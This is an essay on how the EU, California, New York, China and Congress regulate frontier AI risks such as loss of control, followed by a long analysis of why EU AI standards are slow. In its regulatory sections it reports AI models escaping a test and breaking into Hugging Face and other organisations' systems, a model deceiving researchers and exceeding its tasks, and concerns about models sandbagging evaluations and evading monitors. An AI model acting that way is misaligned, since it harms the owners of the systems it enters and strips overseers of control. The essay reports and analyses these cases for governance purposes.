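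Every signatory must examine four risks: loss of control, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. For each one, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one beyond what the model can do now. The developer then explains which safeguards each tier requires, leaves a safety margin, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

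The Code does not specify where a tier should lie. Suppose two developers each give their model 100 tasks in which it must sabotage some code without a monitor noticing. One sets its limit at 20 successes and the other at 60. If both models succeed 40 times, the first developer has to add safeguards and the second can release its model as it is. Both limits are measurable, and both developers could be complying with the Code. In aviation, by contrast, regulators set the limit for a catastrophic failure, and a manufacturer whose aircraft is hard to test still cannot choose a looser one.

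Other parts of the Code are closer to an engineering standard. Independent evaluators must test the model before release, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. After release, outside evaluators must get free access to the model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

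The developer also sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It should also cover developments that affect how well safeguards work. The Code's example is model reasoning becoming harder for people to read. But the Code doesn't prescribe a test of monitorability, so two developers' reports may not be comparable.

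### The first cases

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit.

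In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

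OpenAI didn't formally report another incident, in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made it public in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents did harmless tasks there and that the company could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv adds that the AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

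In October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had entered three outside organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Lawyers object that the Act exempts research and testing before release. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules on loss of control will be weakest in the laboratory, where developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

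### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risk. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* summarises this as a model killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in damage. One listed route to such harm is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of this.

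Every three months, developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains. California therefore regulates internal use, whereas the EU's power to do so is disputed. Developers must disclose what role outside evaluators had, but they do not have to hire any.

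The duty to report incidents is narrow. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not qualify under this definition. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

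New York's RAISE Act originally prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. They kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
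|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Developer sets measurable tiers and must stay within what it judges acceptable | Developer sets thresholds in its own framework | Much as in California |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | Optional |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
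| Enforcement | AI Office, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Attorney General, up to 1 million dollars per violation | Attorney General, up to 1 million dollars, then 3 million |

The penalties differ greatly in size. For a developer with revenue of 50 billion dollars a year, a penalty of a million dollars equals about ten minutes of revenue, while a penalty of 3% of annual revenue is 1.5 billion dollars.

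### China

China sets numerical limits on the content that generative AI models produce. A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654, requires at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 outputs to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. An inspector can check all this in an afternoon, but these tests don't measure whether an agent built on the same model would stop when told to.

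The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, September 2025 guidance from a Chinese standards committee, lists loss of control as a risk but sets no test for it. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, 凤凰网 reported.

### One company's threshold, from definition to decision

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a threshold that deals directly with loss of control. A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

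Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published tests for these two abilities earlier that year. Five tasks require a model to get round oversight without being noticed, and another eleven require it to discover facts about its own set-up and use them. The researchers reason that a model that fails such tasks is very unlikely to be able to scheme effectively in real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five and two of the eleven, so Google judged that it had not reached the level.

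Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, did no better at evading oversight, but it almost always solved three tasks about its own situation that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google again decided that the model had not reached the level. That may well have been right, but the definition doesn't specify how many solved tasks would make it impossible to "rule out" a loss of control. Google had to decide that itself, and another company could have decided differently on the same results. The argument also fails if a model recognises the tasks and does badly on purpose.

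If a model reached the level, Google planned to have an automated monitor read its written reasoning. Google said that safeguards for models that can reason in ways a monitor cannot follow were a matter for research. Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, so the planned safeguard is weakening as the models approach the level where it would apply.

### Have companies kept to their own rules?

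In at least one clear case, a company's rules stopped a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Press accounts collected by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, describe a model that ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

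No regulator had ordered this costly decision about a finished product, so it is good evidence that internal tests can matter. It doesn't show how strict the standard was, since outsiders cannot compare the model's results with a published limit. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Some of the people who did this work have criticized the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, judged current models low-risk but put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Outsiders have little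 way to decide between these accounts, which is an argument for independent audits.

### New proposals

NIST, the US standards institute, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents to communicate, and research on agent security. In an early paper, NIST asks how organisations should identify agents, limit what each may do, and trace actions to whoever authorised them. These are the problems behind the online shop's deleted database. The work is voluntary and concerns agents in use, so it would help the shop more than it would restrain a developer.

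Three bills in Congress would go much further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
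| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government sets safety standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Of the three, it comes closest to letting someone other than the developer set a limit on control. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an earlier group of Senate proposals, including Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, had no timetable for a vote in September. The White House has told frontier developers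 to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

International commitments are looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. *The Next Web* reported criticism that the text is weak because it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

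### Flexible duties or fixed requirements?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation without freezing a useful technology. Recent experience supports this caution. If a law passed in 2025 had told developers to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning, it would already offer less protection than its drafters expected. Developers can also train models to do well on any test that a statute describes. The Code avoids some of these problems by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, a duty that grows stricter as research improves.

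Others argue that developers should not write the limits on their own products. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, signed a letter to the Senate with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others, calling for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). Competition strengthens their argument, because a developer with a lax limit can release sooner than a careful rival. Companies also try to shape the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers, calling it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

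The disagreement is about whether anyone knows a requirement worth writing into law, and the answer depends on the subject. Nobody can yet say what score on a sabotage test makes a model too dangerous to release, so a number in a statute would be a guess. But inspectors can already test stop commands, the protection of logs and the expiry of permissions, so the case for waiting is much weaker for these controls. A regulator could set minimum requirements for them now and tighten them later.

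The FDA's change plans offer a compromise for capability limits, because the manufacturer proposes the limit but needs the agency's approval to adopt or relax it. Under the Code, a developer normally submits its model report by the day of release and needs no approval. If a regulator had to approve the tiers, they would remain adaptable, but the company would no longer make the final decision. The regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a bad limit and enough staff to reject it before the next model arrives.

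## Why are AI standards slow to agree, and who decides what they say?

The European Commission has not yet asked for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, so no developer of such a model can gain a presumption of conformity by following one. It requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, but by October 2026 only one had come out, on how a company manages quality. The standards on logging, human oversight and risk management were still drafts, and EU lawmakers had postponed the duties that depend on them.

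### From the request to the Official Journal

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. According to Portail Qualité, it had 35 documents in development in July 2026. The committee missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August, but the committee missed that deadline too, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

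A working group writes each draft, and Commission officials comment on it. National standards bodies from CEN's 34 member countries then open the draft to public comment and vote on it. It passes if enough countries, representing enough people, support it. The committee answers the comments, and a second vote follows unless the committee uses its new right to skip it. Finally, the Commission checks the published standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

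The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only one to have gone most of the way:

| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to a draft for public comment | May 2023 to October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public comment and first vote | October 2025 to January 2026 | 3 months |
| Answering comments and final vote | February to June 2026 | 4 months |
| Publication | August or October 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
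| Assessment and citation by the Commission | No citation on record | Open |

The publication date is uncertain. CEN's catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026), gave 4 August, while the Parliament's researchers give October. If the October date is right, the whole process took 41 months, and about 70% of that had passed before the public could comment, so skipping the final vote saves little time.

EN 18286 could not skip it anyway, because the draft failed its first vote on both counts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments.

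There is no record that the Commission has cited any standard under the AI Act. It had cited none by February 2026, and CEN's entry for EN 18286 was still marked "Not Harmonized" in June. The October update from the Parliament's researchers mentions the standard's publication but no citation. Following EN 18286 therefore does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

### The postponement

The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One of its stated reasons is the lack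 of standards.

The new timetable leaves little slack. CEN plans to publish the logging standard a year after its draft opened for comment. If the human oversight standard, whose draft opened in August 2026, takes as long, it will be published around August 2027, four months before the first duties start. In those four months, the Commission would have to assess the standard, and providers would have to redesign and retest their products.

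### Why it takes so long

AI standards are slow to agree partly because many parties are involved. The editor of EN 18286 proposed an answer to each of the 1,288 comments on it, and the group then met in London for five days. Discussing every comment would have left less than two minutes for each, even at eight hours a day, so the group discussed only the answers that somebody had challenged. But drafting took most of the 41 months, and the public stages and voting took only about seven.

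The drafters began before they knew what the law would require. The European Commission requested the standards 14 months before the final AI Act appeared, and replaced the request in 2025 to match the finished text. Using the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could have saved some work, but the Commission concluded that it was unsuitable, partly because it uses a different meaning of "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include lost revenue, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people.

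The committee also has to write one text for very different products. EN 18286 and the draft on human oversight both apply to any sector. A hospital's sepsis alarm may need a response within minutes, while a recruiter can correct a wrong rejection days later. A requirement that fits both is likely to be vague. Yet the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that others can reproduce. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main faults they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

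Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This works for a light barrier on a press but works badly for human oversight, which depends heavily on the overseers' training and workload.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, probably came first because it could build on decades of similar standards, such as ISO 9001 for companies in general and ISO 13485 for makers of medical devices. Inspectors can learn from it which procedures a provider should have, including those for monitoring a product after release and reporting serious incidents, but not how fast a particular agent must stop.

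The technology also changes while the standards are being written. The Commission made its request two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when few companies let an AI system administer their servers overnight. Internationally, ISO/IEC approved its project on how to evaluate large language models only around the start of 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The committee now has to describe tests for models that will be several generations old by the time companies read the document.

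More time would not solve the last problem, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what is acceptable. The AI Act requires human oversight to be proportionate to the risk and residual risks to be "acceptable". Engineers can establish that a company takes nine days to reopen a wrongly rejected job application, but they cannot measure whether nine days is acceptable, because that depends on how much the applicant's interests should count against the employer's costs.

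### Should a private committee settle such questions?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that standardisation was arguably where the real rule-making would take place. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards they write. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that EU law name subjects that standards may not define, such as fundamental rights and ethical values.

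In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott*, a dispute over building stone. In 2024, in a case about toy safety standards, it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such texts, which standards bodies normally sell. The Commission interprets that ruling as covering a standard only after it has been cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under that interpretation, the public has no right to see drafts or the minutes that would show who argued for what.

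Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that it had none of these documents. CEN and CENELEC's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But according to ETUC, only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered. If 75 of those 146 came from outside industry, the share among all 195 could be anywhere from 38% to 64%, depending on the 49 who did not answer. Some "independents" may also be consultants to AI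 companies, which is what the campaigners want to know, and even an accurate count would not show who wrote the clauses.

CEN and CENELEC defended themselves in an annex to the Commission's reply, saying that their rules keep working documents internal but that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body. They also said they had done more than usual to keep the public informed about their AI work, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. According to an article in The European Files, bringing all parties together leads to a common interpretation of the law, which builds trust.

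The failed vote on EN 18286 supports part of this defence, because it shows that public consultation is more than a formality. But the public could comment only after 29 months of drafting, when a document's structure is hard to change.

The EU also pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year, which covers every subject from toys to AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for quality and risk management, but these groups say that the length of the process and the cost of taking part limit their involvement. Slow drafting favours industry because a large company can send an engineer to meetings for three years, which a charity with two employees usually cannot do.

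The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because members would have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. AI companies could not make that declaration, and the committee would lose people who know how the systems work. This is a good argument against excluding them but a weak one against disclosure, since an AI company's engineer could stay on the committee while everyone knew who paid them. The Commission also objected that openness could hurt the standards bodies' business, but this deserves little weight where the resulting standards may affect people's rights.

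The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. She also made several suggestions, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In a letter in April 2026, she had pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

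The Commission can refuse a standard, but it cannot write one through this process. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote. After the Commission cites a standard, the Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The draft on risk management lets each provider decide how much risk the public must bear. That is arguably worse than leaving the decision to the engineers on standards committees, because a provider is even less accountable to the public. It would be better for committees to specify how to measure something, such as an overseer's response time, and for a public authority to set the limit, as in aviation.

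### Ways to speed it up

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver standards or deliver inadequate ones. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows the standards. This would leave the difficult choices to a public body. But in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use the power. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

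Common specifications have drawbacks too. The Commission would need technical experts, many of whom work for the companies it regulates. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes an unsolved copyright problem. The Commission risks lawsuits if it copies international standards without paying for them, but if it leaves them out, its rules could diverge from those in other countries. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, has also been critical of common specifications, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

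In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming the whole standards system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes clearer deadlines, a defined role for common specifications as a fallback, and more use of technical documents from other organisations. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to involve small firms, academics and civil society, and standards written under EU law would be free to read. The Commission expects the average drafting time to fall from six years to four.

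Four years would still be too slow for AI. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from request to publication and was well over a year late, although the four years may be counted from a different starting point. A developer that replaces its model every three months would release 16 versions in four years. The Parliament and the Council must also approve the reform, so it will probably come too late for the standards now in preparation. Small Business Standards and two other groups welcomed the reform's aims in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) but asked for stronger representation of small firms.

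The most useful part for AI may be the proposal to let providers rely on provisional documents until a full standard is ready. For example, CEN could issue a short text on protecting logs from tampering without waiting for agreement on which events to log. But a provisional text risks becoming permanent, because companies that have built their products around it will resist any change that makes them start again.

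Standards for single sectors would be much less vague. A committee on breast-scan software can discuss missed tumours and radiologists' working hours instead of "risks" and "overseers". The omnibus moves partway towards this sector-by-sector approach. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and that the Commission can add AI requirements under the machinery law instead. For other products, such as medical devices and lifts, the Commission can limit the Act where sector law already has similar requirements.

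This approach suits products that belong to one sector, but the online shop's server agent doesn't belong to just one, and the same model may also answer customers and negotiate with suppliers. If each sector wrote its own rules for stopping an agent, a developer could face a dozen slightly different tests of the same stop command. It makes more sense for one standard to cover functions such as stopping and logging, and for sector standards to set the time limits and acceptable error rates.

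### Too early or too late?

A standard that comes too early can entrench weak practice, because a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity and has little legal reason to do better. If a logging standard published in May 2027 did not require logs to record an agent's permissions, and a revision took as long as EN 18286 did, the omission would last until October 2030. Aviation used one edition of its software standard from 1992 to 2011, but methods of writing software by hand changed far more slowly in those years than AI does now.

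Delay also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. Suppose a recruitment program handles 10,000 applications a month and wrongly rejects 2% of them because of a fault that proper oversight would have caught. Over the 16-month postponement, it would wrongly reject 3,200 people. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, but few of those people would learn that they had grounds for complaint. Companies also keep building products in the meantime, and adding a log or a stop function to a finished product costs more than designing one in.

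Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement from the opposite side. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", since the EU has only given itself more time. She is right that a later date makes none of the hard questions easier. But the extra months help if the committee uses them to finish the drafts. Without the postponement, providers would have faced the duties in August 2026 with no cited standard.

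The case for waiting is weak for controls that inspectors can already test, such as the protection of logs. For methods that may soon be out of date, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, the Commission could cite a standard for a fixed period, say two years. The presumption would then lapse unless someone showed that the method still worked. Providers would lose some certainty, and the committee would have to revisit the subject more often, which is a burden with 35 projects already open. But providers who wanted to keep the presumption would have a reason to produce the evidence, and regulators would no longer have to prove that the standard had failed.
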